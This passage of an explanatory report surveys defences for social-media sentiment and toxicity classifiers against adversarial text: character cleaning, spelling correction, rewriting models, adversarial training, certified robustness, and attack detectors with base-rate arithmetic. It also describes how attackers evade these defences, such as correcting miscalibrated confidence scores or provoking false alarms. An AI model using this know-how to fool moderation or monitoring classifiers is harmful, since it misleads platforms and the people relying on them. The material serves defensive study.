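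Removing direction controls is less of a problem because they affect only the displayed order. A genuine post that mixes Hebrew and English keeps its words in the right stored order without them. Tables that replace lookalike letters need more care, because one that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would garble a post in Russian. A safer rule replaces letters only in words that mix alphabets, although it misses words made entirely of lookalikes.

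Cleaning can also help a classifier label genuine posts correctly. *Data interference* describes lookalikes as widespread on social media and gives examples of the word "love" written in unusual characters. A classifier that doesn't recognise the decorated word misses the sentiment.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* also found that cleaning texts as they arrived for classification was an effective defence, but cleaning the training data removed altered examples from which the model could have learned. The final version therefore trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies.

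### Reading the text as displayed

Another option is to render the post as an image and use character recognition to turn it back into text. This handles invisible characters, lookalikes, reorderings and deletions, and needs no table, because the recogniser works from what a reader sees. It does nothing about visible misspellings or synonyms.

Character recognition introduces its own errors. If a recogniser reads 99.5% of characters correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 0.995^200, or about 37%, chance of reading a 200-character post without a mistake. Most of those mistakes would be harmless, but one in the post's only opinion word does the same damage as an attacker's typo. A recogniser built for printed documents may also drop emoji or turn them into stray symbols, and it has to handle every script used on the platform. Drawing and reading each post is much slower than looking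 characters up in a table, so a firm might reserve this method for posts with characters the table doesn't cover.

### Spelling correction and slang

Misspellings use ordinary characters, so character cleaning does not change them. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) say that a spell-checker can easily detect character-level attacks. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) agree in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that correction works well against these attacks, but note that such defences are weaker against common synonyms and rewritten sentences.

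Spelling correction can also remove the opinion from a social media post. A simple corrector replaces each unknown word with the nearest word in its dictionary. It might change "the camera is meh" to "the camera is me", which expresses no opinion. "Bussin", slang for very good, could become "busing". Shortening "sooo goood" to "so good" keeps the label but loses some of the enthusiasm, which matters if the firm uses the score and not just the label.

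A corrector that uses the surrounding words will make fewer of these mistakes, but a short post gives it little context. A firm could set its corrector to leave unchanged any unknown word that many accounts use. The corrector could still change new slang until enough accounts used it, and an attacker with many accounts could use them to try to get a misspelling accepted.

### Rewriting the post before classifying it

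Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model to undo alterations. Their system, ATINTER, places the model T5 between the incoming text and the classifier. To make training data, they ran TextFooler on a collection of texts and saved every intermediate version, x₁ to x_k, as it turned an original x into an adversarial text. The rewriter T then learned two rules:

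T(xᵢ) = x for every altered version xᵢ
T(x) = x

The second rule teaches it to leave unaltered text alone.

The table shows results for film-review phrases averaging about nine words, with BERT as the classifier. Accuracy under attack here means 100% minus the attack success rate. The attacks had no query limit.

| Texts | No defence | Training on altered examples | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.4% | 88.4% | 92.0% |
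| TextFooler | 4.8% | 5.7% | 24.0% |
| PWWS | 13.4% | 13.2% | 22.9% |
| BAE | 33.9% | 34.6% | 34.2% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% | 23.1% | 40.5% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 18.6% | 10.1% | 25.3% |

Rewriting text before classifying it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by only 0.4 percentage points. It also helped against misspellings, even though the rewriter was trained only on examples with replaced words. But TextFooler attacks still succeeded 76% of the time.

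The lack of progress against BAE may be partly due to how success is measured. BAE often changes the sentiment of a text, but a defence counts as successful whenever the classifier keeps its original label, even if a new label would be right.

Larger rewriters did better. The smallest version of T5 averaged 21.9% across the five attacks, hardly more than the 20.4% with no defence, while a version with three billion parameters averaged 45.9%. The main drawback is speed. The standard system took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains part of the classifier, so it would take about 26 hours to process a million posts one at a time.

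A firm can add a rewriter to a classifier that it can't retrain. The rewriter trained for BERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1% without further training. Some of this protection may come from making the attacker's search harder, because when the rewriter turns several candidates into the same text, the attacker can't tell which was closer to working. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that someone could attack the rewriter itself, but they did not explore this.

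### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training tries to make the classifier itself resistant. In its ideal form, it looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average, over all training texts, of

max over allowed x′ of L(x′, y; θ)

where y is the original label and L measures how wrong the model is about the altered text x′. Finding the worst alteration of every text at every training step takes too much computation. Most researchers instead run an existing attack once and add the altered texts, with their original labels, to the training data.

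Training classifiers on altered examples has had disappointing results. Morris and colleagues found in 2020 that it did not significantly improve robustness. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, a classifier trained this way gained less than a point against the word-level attacks, became more vulnerable to misspellings and lost four points on unaltered text.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports a more encouraging result for DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on short film reviews. Training on texts altered by DeepWordBug raised accuracy against that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%. The gain against three word-level attacks was only three to six points, and accuracy on unaltered text fell by about two points.

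How much this training helps therefore depends on whether an attack makes the kind of change the classifier saw in training. Salman and colleagues also found that, with spam texts, resistance carried over almost completely to similar attacks but was much weaker against lookalike characters, which character cleaning handles better.

Poor training examples may also harm the classifier. Attacks sometimes reverse a text's sentiment, and training on such a text with its original label teaches the classifier, for example, to label a review that calls a film wonderful as negative. People would have to check at least a sample of the labels to know how often this happens.

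Salman and colleagues got better results by combining adversarial training with several classifiers that split text into tokens differently. They labelled a message as spam even if only a minority of the classifiers flagged it, which caught more altered spam but also blocked more genuine messages. This suits a filter when missing spam is worse than blocking a genuine message. A firm looking for hidden complaints could use the same rule to label posts negative, but in an opinion index it would make the public seem angrier than it is.

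### Robustness that comes from miscalibrated scores

A defence can also appear to work because the classifier reports misleading confidence. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Dividing its raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, changes the confidence but not the label:

P(negative) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Here a and b are the raw scores for negative and positive. In the earlier example "I hate this so much!", they differed by about 7.5, which gives a probability of 0.9995 at the normal temperature of 1. If replacing a word narrows the difference to 5, the probability falls to 0.993, and the attacker knows that the change helped. At a temperature of 0.1, the differences become 75 and 50, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both probabilities to exactly 1. The attacker then can't tell that the change helped, although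 the classifier is just as easy to fool.

*Extreme Miscalibration* tested this by making DeBERTa overconfident without changing any of its predictions. Acting as attackers, the researchers then chose a new temperature that made the confidence scores fit a set of labelled texts. They used the corrected scores to search for adversarial texts and tried those texts on the unmodified classifier.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack, normal | Overconfident | Overconfident, attacker corrects the scores |
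|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |

The apparent improvement almost vanished. Some training methods also produce a false improvement by accident. One method borrowed from image research seemed to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%, but accuracy fell to 18.4% once the researchers corrected the scores.

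This false protection shouldn't hinder an attacker who sees only labels. Texts prepared on another model also still fooled the overconfident classifier, though less often than texts found with corrected scores.

The paper recommends this correction in all tests of robustness. It also found that training at a temperature of 200, which forces a model to push its raw scores further apart, gave a modest gain that remained after the correction. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% against TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% against DeepWordBug, but fell by one point on unaltered text.

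### Proving that the label cannot change

All the tests so far used particular attacks, and a better search might find texts that those attacks missed. Certified methods instead try to prove that no search could succeed within stated limits. Let S(wᵢ) be the set of words that may replace the i-th word of a post, including the word itself. A certificate for the post x guarantees that

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ in which each word comes from S(wᵢ)

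A 20-word post with five options per word has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion, so a program can't check them one by one. One method calculates the lowest and highest values that each number inside the model could take as the words vary. If the lowest possible score for "negative" is still above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted substitution can change the result. These ranges tend to widen from one layer of the model to the next, so the method may fail to certify a safe post.

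Another method classifies many random versions of the post and takes the most common label. Suppose 95% of the versions are classified as negative, and the permitted substitutions can shift the mix of random versions by at most 30 percentage points. Then at least 65% of the versions of any altered post will still be classified as negative, so the post's label can't change. The program estimates the 95% from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

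SAFER, a method of this second type, shows that a certificate may give little protection against an ordinary attack. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 4.8% to 8.7%, and lowered accuracy on unaltered text by three points. TextFooler can use words outside SAFER's lists of synonyms, so many of its texts may fall outside the guarantee.

A proof about word substitutions also doesn't cover misspellings, added emoji or paraphrases. It doesn't show that the label is right either, since a classifier that mislabels the original can be certified to give every permitted version the same wrong label. If the permitted substitutes for "silly" include "wonderful", the certificate guarantees a mistake, because both versions must get the same label. A longer list of substitutes therefore makes the guarantee broader but not necessarily more useful.

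### Two recent defences against harmful content

ARHOCD, a defence from Chai and colleagues dated December 2025, deals with hate speech, rumours and extremist posts, and they did not test it on sentiment. Its central step is to rephrase each incoming post several times with a language model and average the classifier's scores for the original and the rephrasings, because an alteration that works in one wording may not work in the others. The full system also combines five classifiers, gives more weight to the more reliable predictions, and trains both the classifiers and the weighting on altered examples.

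The table gives attack success rates on tweets about news events, where the task was to identify rumours. "Repair" means a language model tried to remove the alterations.

| Attack | BERT, no defence | BERT, training on altered examples | BERT, repair | BERT, rephrasing | Five classifiers, rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 56.9% | 50.6% | 19.4% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| TextFooler with stricter constraints | 58.3% | 48.7% | 21.0% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
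| TREPAT (edits from a language model) | 43.6% | 39.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| ExplainDrive (mixed changes) | 75.0% | 63.4% | 34.5% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

Rewording the post with a language model made by far the largest difference, and simple repair did nearly as well as averaging. The full system's extra parts added less. An attack absent from its training succeeded in 13.2% of attempts against the full system, compared with 15.4% against the best rival that the researchers had strengthened in similar ways.

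Chai and colleagues also derive a minimum probability of a correct label when one classifier reads N rephrasings:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the classifier's score across wordings, and δ is the distance between its average score and the cut-off. Under the formula, enough rephrasings make an error almost impossible, provided that the average score is on the correct side of the cut-off and the scores vary independently. Rephrasings of the same post, however, are likely to share errors. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², however many rephrasings the model writes.

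For sentiment analysis, the rephrasing would also have to preserve tone. A language model that makes every complaint slightly more polite would push the average sentiment towards neutral, and one that takes sarcasm literally could reverse the sentiment.

*Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) presents the other defence, which protects Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, from added negations. It deals with abusive comments, not sentiment. In most of this literature, the error is that the classifier's output changes when the meaning hasn't. Here, adding "not" before an insult changes the meaning, but the toxicity score stays high when it should fall. Perspective gave a score of 0.80 to a comment that ended "you are not an idiot".

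Their program splits a comment into segments, finds the negated ones and reverses the score of any that contain an insult. It then calculates

toxicity = Σ wᵢtᵢ + Σ wⱼ(1 − tⱼ)

where t is Perspective's score for a segment, w is the segment's share of the words, and the second sum covers the reversed segments. This cut the example's score to 0.107. On two sets of 382 and 418 negated comments, Perspective alone called only 0.3% non-toxic, while the two best versions of the program called between 82% and 87% non-toxic.

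These results probably overstate how well the defence works. Both sets contained only negated comments, and the researchers counted "non-toxic" as the right answer every time, so a program that approved everything would have scored 100%. Averaging over segments also lowers scores by itself. In the example, it brought the score down to 0.198 without reversing anything, because the harmless words outnumbered the insult. A real insult in a long comment might get a low score for the same reason, so the program also needs a test on abusive comments that contain a harmless "not".

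## Detecting altered posts at the scale of a platform

A detector picks out the posts that look altered, whereas cleaning and retraining change how a classifier handles every post. An operator can then discard the flagged posts, send them to a human reviewer or investigate the accounts behind them. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that discarding suits sentiment analysis. A firm that wants to know what its customers think gains nothing from an attacker's post, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

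### Clues in the wording

The simplest detectors flag any text with unusually high perplexity, because an awkward synonym usually makes a text less predictable. Yoo and colleagues set such a detector to flag 10% of unaltered long film reviews. It caught 49% of the reviews altered by TextFooler but only 27% of those altered by BAE, probably because BAE picks words to which a language model assigns high probability.

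Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity*, looked for patterns in film reviews paraphrased by a program. The program's sentences tended to be shorter than the originals and to use more common words, such as "various responses" for "knee-jerk reactions". It also sometimes repeated words, as in "own own hot air". Their detector measured sentence length, repeated phrases, how common each word was, how closely the words were related in meaning, and the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

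On about 600 sentences, half of them paraphrased, this detector was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the best earlier method. Its equal error rate was 18.4%, meaning that at one setting it missed 18.4% of the altered sentences and wrongly flagged the same share of the originals. But several of its clues were faults of one early program, such as writing "own own", which a current language model rarely does. Genuine posts are also often short and full of common words.

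### Clues in the classifier's reaction

Many attacks stop as soon as the label flips, so undoing a single replacement can be enough to flip it back. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, built a detector on this weakness. It hides each word w in turn, runs the classifier again and calculates

reaction(w) = (score of the label first predicted) − (highest score of any other label)

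A result below zero means that the label changes when w is hidden. In one example, the classifier labelled a review containing "the worst trash I have ever seen" negative by a margin of 6.89. Hiding "worst" cut the margin to 3.43 but did not change the label. An attack then changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the label became positive by 4.02. Hiding "tough" gave −3.64, which means the label changed back to negative. A second program learned from many such examples which patterns in these results suggest an attack.

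This detector achieved an F1 score of 0.92 on long film reviews but only 0.74 on short ones. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short text may contain only a few words that matter, so a genuine opinion word can look much like an attacker's replacement. Rusert (2025) retested the method on short reviews in *RedHerring Attack* and found accuracies between 55.5% and 77.1%, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing.

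The method is also slow, because the classifier has to run once for every word. The newest detector discussed here, from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, needs only two runs. It relies on ELECTRA, a language model that learned to spot words that another model had swapped. ELECTRA gives each word a probability of being a replacement. The detector hides the five most suspicious words and calculates

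S = (P(y | x) − P(y | x with five words hidden))²

where y is the label the classifier first predicted. It flags the text if S is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3. In one case, an attack had made a classifier label a sports story as science and technology, with a confidence of 0.63. After the detector hid the suspicious words, the classifier returned to "sports" with a confidence of 0.98.

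Zhu and colleagues' method processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, while the word-by-word method took 384 seconds. At those speeds, a million items would take about 4 hours with Zhu's method and 44 hours with the word-by-word method.

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) hid important words one at a time and measured how far the classifier's internal vector for the whole text moved, instead of measuring changes in its output. The vector moved about twice as far for altered texts as for unaltered ones. Hiding random words produced almost the same ratio, which suggests that the whole altered text is unstable, not just the replaced words.

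The detector's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% across 18 combinations of classifier, attack and dataset. The paper describes this as over 85%. The average was above 85%, but five combinations were not. The method needs access to the classifier's internals, so a firm that rents its classifier from another company could not use the method directly.

### Training on known attacks

Another approach is to train a detector on the output of existing attack programs. Asthana and colleagues built *TCAB* partly for this purpose, because they expect many attackers to use whichever public tool is most convenient. Their detectors combined a version of BERT with measures of unusual characters, awkward phrasing and the target classifier's behaviour.

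On tweets about climate change, the best detector achieved a balanced accuracy of 91.8%, which is the average of the share of altered tweets it caught and the share of unaltered tweets it passed. When asked to identify which of eleven attacks, if any, had altered a tweet, the best detector was right 80.4% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

This result is the most relevant one here for social media, but the detector had trained on the same attacks it was tested on. Many of those attacks alter characters, which makes them easier to detect. Unfamiliar attacks can be much harder to detect. When Tuck and Verma trained their detector on misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack's word replacements, its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.65. There was no such drop when they trained it on BERT-Attack and tested it on misspellings.

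### Stealth as a miss rate

An attack's stealth towards a detector is the share of altered posts that the detector misses at a fixed false-alarm rate:

miss rate = (altered posts that the detector does not flag) / (all altered posts)

Like a reader's suspicion rate, this number means little without the false-alarm rate.

The table shows the percentage of altered film reviews that each detector misses when it wrongly flags 10% of the unaltered ones. Flagging 10% of reviews at random would miss 90% of the altered ones. Yoo and colleagues tested the detectors based on perplexity, rare words and unusual internal values. The rare-word detector swaps rare words for common synonyms and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident. Their own detector, based on unusual internal values, compares the numbers inside the classifier with those for ordinary training texts. The other two results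 come from Zhu and colleagues, who used the same collection of attacks.

| Detector | Long reviews, TextFooler | Long reviews, BAE | Short reviews, TextFooler | Short reviews, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.3% | 73.0% | 68.3% | 77.8% |
| Rare words | 15.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% | 65.3% |
| Unusual internal values | 3.4% | 6.2% | 33.9% | 52.0% |
| Hiding every word in turn | 2.4% | 4.1% | – | – |
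| RTD-Guard | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | – |

The best detectors miss very few altered long reviews, but the table lacks some results that matter for social media. The long reviews have a median length of 161 words and the short ones 16, about the length of a tweet. Zhu and colleagues did not test the short reviews, and their shortest texts were news items with a median of 44 words.

Hiding five words removes nearly a third of a 16-word post, so it could easily change the label of an unaltered post too. Zhu and colleagues note that the least natural words in unaltered text are usually names and connecting words, which seldom express the opinion. That may not hold for slang. In "ngl this phone slaps", "slaps" expresses the sentiment and is also the word most likely to look out of place.

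### When one post in a thousand is altered

Most tests of detectors use equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, which is as unrealistic here as in the reader studies. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1,000 are altered. A detector catches 900 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980. The share of flagged posts that are truly altered is

900 / (900 + 19,980) ≈ 4.3%

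The same detector would be right 94% of the time on a test where half the posts were altered, and about 98% of the time on the live feed. Accuracy is a misleading measure on the live feed, because so few posts there are altered that a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

A detector's F1 score depends on how common altered posts are, but its catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate does not. In one test by Yoo and colleagues, about one text in ten was altered, rather than half. Their detector still caught 98.8% of the altered texts, but its F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.74.

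The usual false-alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for a platform. In the invented example, it would produce 99,900 wrong flags, so about 99% of the flagged posts would be unaltered even if the detector caught every altered post. If a detector caught 90% of altered posts, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half its flags to be right. Yoo and colleagues say researchers should raise the standard as detectors improve, but Zhu and colleagues still used 10% four years later.

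Lowering a detector's threshold so that it flags more posts can therefore do more harm than good. Mosca and colleagues suggest a lower threshold where missed attacks would be disastrous, particularly if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. In their test on long reviews, lowering it raised the share of altered texts caught from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. On the invented platform, the same change would catch 32 more altered posts but raise about 72,000 more false alarms.

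Human reviewers can't easily fix this. Checking all 20,880 flagged posts at 30 seconds each would take 174 hours, and only about one in 23 would be altered. If reviewers suspected posts at the same rates as readers in the 2023 survey (60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of unaltered ones), they would confirm about 543 altered posts and 4,276 genuine ones, so only 11% of the confirmed posts would be altered. The true share could be even lower, because an odd phrase that triggers a false alarm may also make a reviewer suspicious.

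Discarding every flagged post removes the need for review but can distort a sentiment index. Suppose genuine opinion is evenly split, and the detector wrongly flags 3% of negative posts and 1% of positive ones, perhaps because angry people use more unusual language. Discarding the flagged posts would raise the positive share among genuine posts from 50% to 50.5%. By comparison, the 1,000 altered posts could have moved an index of a million posts by at most 0.1 percentage points if each flipped one label.

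A detector's flags are much more reliable where the altered posts are concentrated. If all 1,000 are among 10,000 posts about a single brand, the same detector flags 900 of them and only 180 of the 9,000 genuine posts, so about 83% of its flags are correct. A firm that monitors a brand under attack could therefore get good results from a detector that would overwhelm the platform's reviewers. The firm would not know in advance that the brand was under attack, but an unexplained jump in flags would be a reason to investigate.

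### Restoring trust after deliberate false alarms

Rusert also found that attackers can make a detector unreliable by provoking false alarms on texts that the classifier still labels correctly. The proposed remedy is to accept an alarm only if the classifier's confidence is below a chosen level. Ordinary attacks tend to leave that confidence low, whereas texts designed to cause false alarms leave it high.

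With a cut-off of about 0.9 on news items, the check raised the rare-word detector's accuracy on texts designed to cause false alarms from 34.9% to 82.6%, but the detector's catch rate for ordinary attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. The check requires no retraining. In a test on short film reviews, retraining a different detector on these false-alarm texts improved its accuracy by only five to nine percentage points.

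A confidence check depends on the classifier's confidence scores being reliable. An overconfident classifier like the one described in the previous section would make the check dismiss genuine alarms. An attacker could also keep changing a text until the classifier was confident in the wrong label. Yoo and colleagues tested this kind of attack, though not against a confidence check. It made their own detector somewhat less effective, but perplexity and rare words became better clues because the attack had to change more words. An attacker would therefore find it harder to evade several kinds of detector at once, as long as the operator controls their combined false-alarm rate.

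### What the accounts can add

A platform can also check how old an account is, when it posts, which other accounts it acts with, and how often it posts near-duplicates. These signals can make a weak detector much more useful.

Suppose that half of the altered posts in the earlier example and 2% of the genuine ones come from accounts less than a week old, and that account age doesn't affect the detector's errors. If reviewers look only at flagged posts from new accounts, they see 450 altered posts and about 400 genuine ones. Their workload falls from 20,880 posts to about 850, and more than half of those are altered. But they miss the other 550 altered posts, and an attacker can avoid the rule by using older accounts.

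Near-copies are easy to find when an attacker changes only a few words. A simple method compares every run of three consecutive words in two posts. A 20-word post has 18 such runs. Replacing two well-separated words in the middle changes six and leaves 12, so the two versions together contain 24 different runs and share half of them. Unrelated posts usually share almost none. A thorough rewrite by a language model would leave far fewer matches.

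Timing can still connect rewritten posts, for example if 200 new accounts praise the same company's shares within ten minutes. The behaviour-only bot detector described earlier was just as accurate after researchers rewrote the bots' tweets. But genuine users also act together. Fans post the same slogan, campaigners copy a suggested message, and thousands of people share one headline. Coordination is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that anyone has altered a post to fool a classifier.

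The platform and the monitoring firm may also each hold only part of the useful evidence. The platform knows the most about its accounts but may not know which sentiment classifier the firm uses, so it can't measure that classifier's outputs. The firm can measure them but may have little account information beyond what is public. The platform also has less reason to protect another company's sentiment index than to remove fake accounts.

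### Which changes escape which observer

The table compares what a reader is likely to notice when shown only the altered post with what a program can find in the text.

| Change | Reader | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters and close lookalikes | Usually can't see them | Can find them easily by checking the characters |
| Misspellings | Can see them, but may take them for typos | Can find them with a spell-checker, along with slang and genuine typos |
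| Synonyms from a thesaurus or word vectors | Often finds them odd | Can't find them by spelling, but can find most in long reviews by hiding words |
| Words proposed by a language model | May find them less odd, but often reads a different sentiment | Misses most with perplexity, but finds most in long reviews by hiding words |
| Rewriting by a current language model | May notice nothing if the content survives | Has no small set of replaced words to find |
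| Added emoji | Can see them, but has little reason to suspect them | Can't easily distinguish them from ordinary use |

Invisible characters may have unpredictable effects on a program that doesn't check for them. Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors of machine-written text, and invisible characters caused a surge of false alarms on human writing in three of them but no surge in four others. Synonyms and misspellings caused no such surge in any of the nine. Because these detectors were designed to identify machine authorship rather than tampering, their reactions to invisible characters can't replace a direct check for them.

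A perfect detector of machine-written text would find posts that a language model had rewritten to mislead sentiment analysis, but it would also flag everyone who had used a chatbot to correct their grammar or translate a complaint. It would miss posts that a person had altered by hand.
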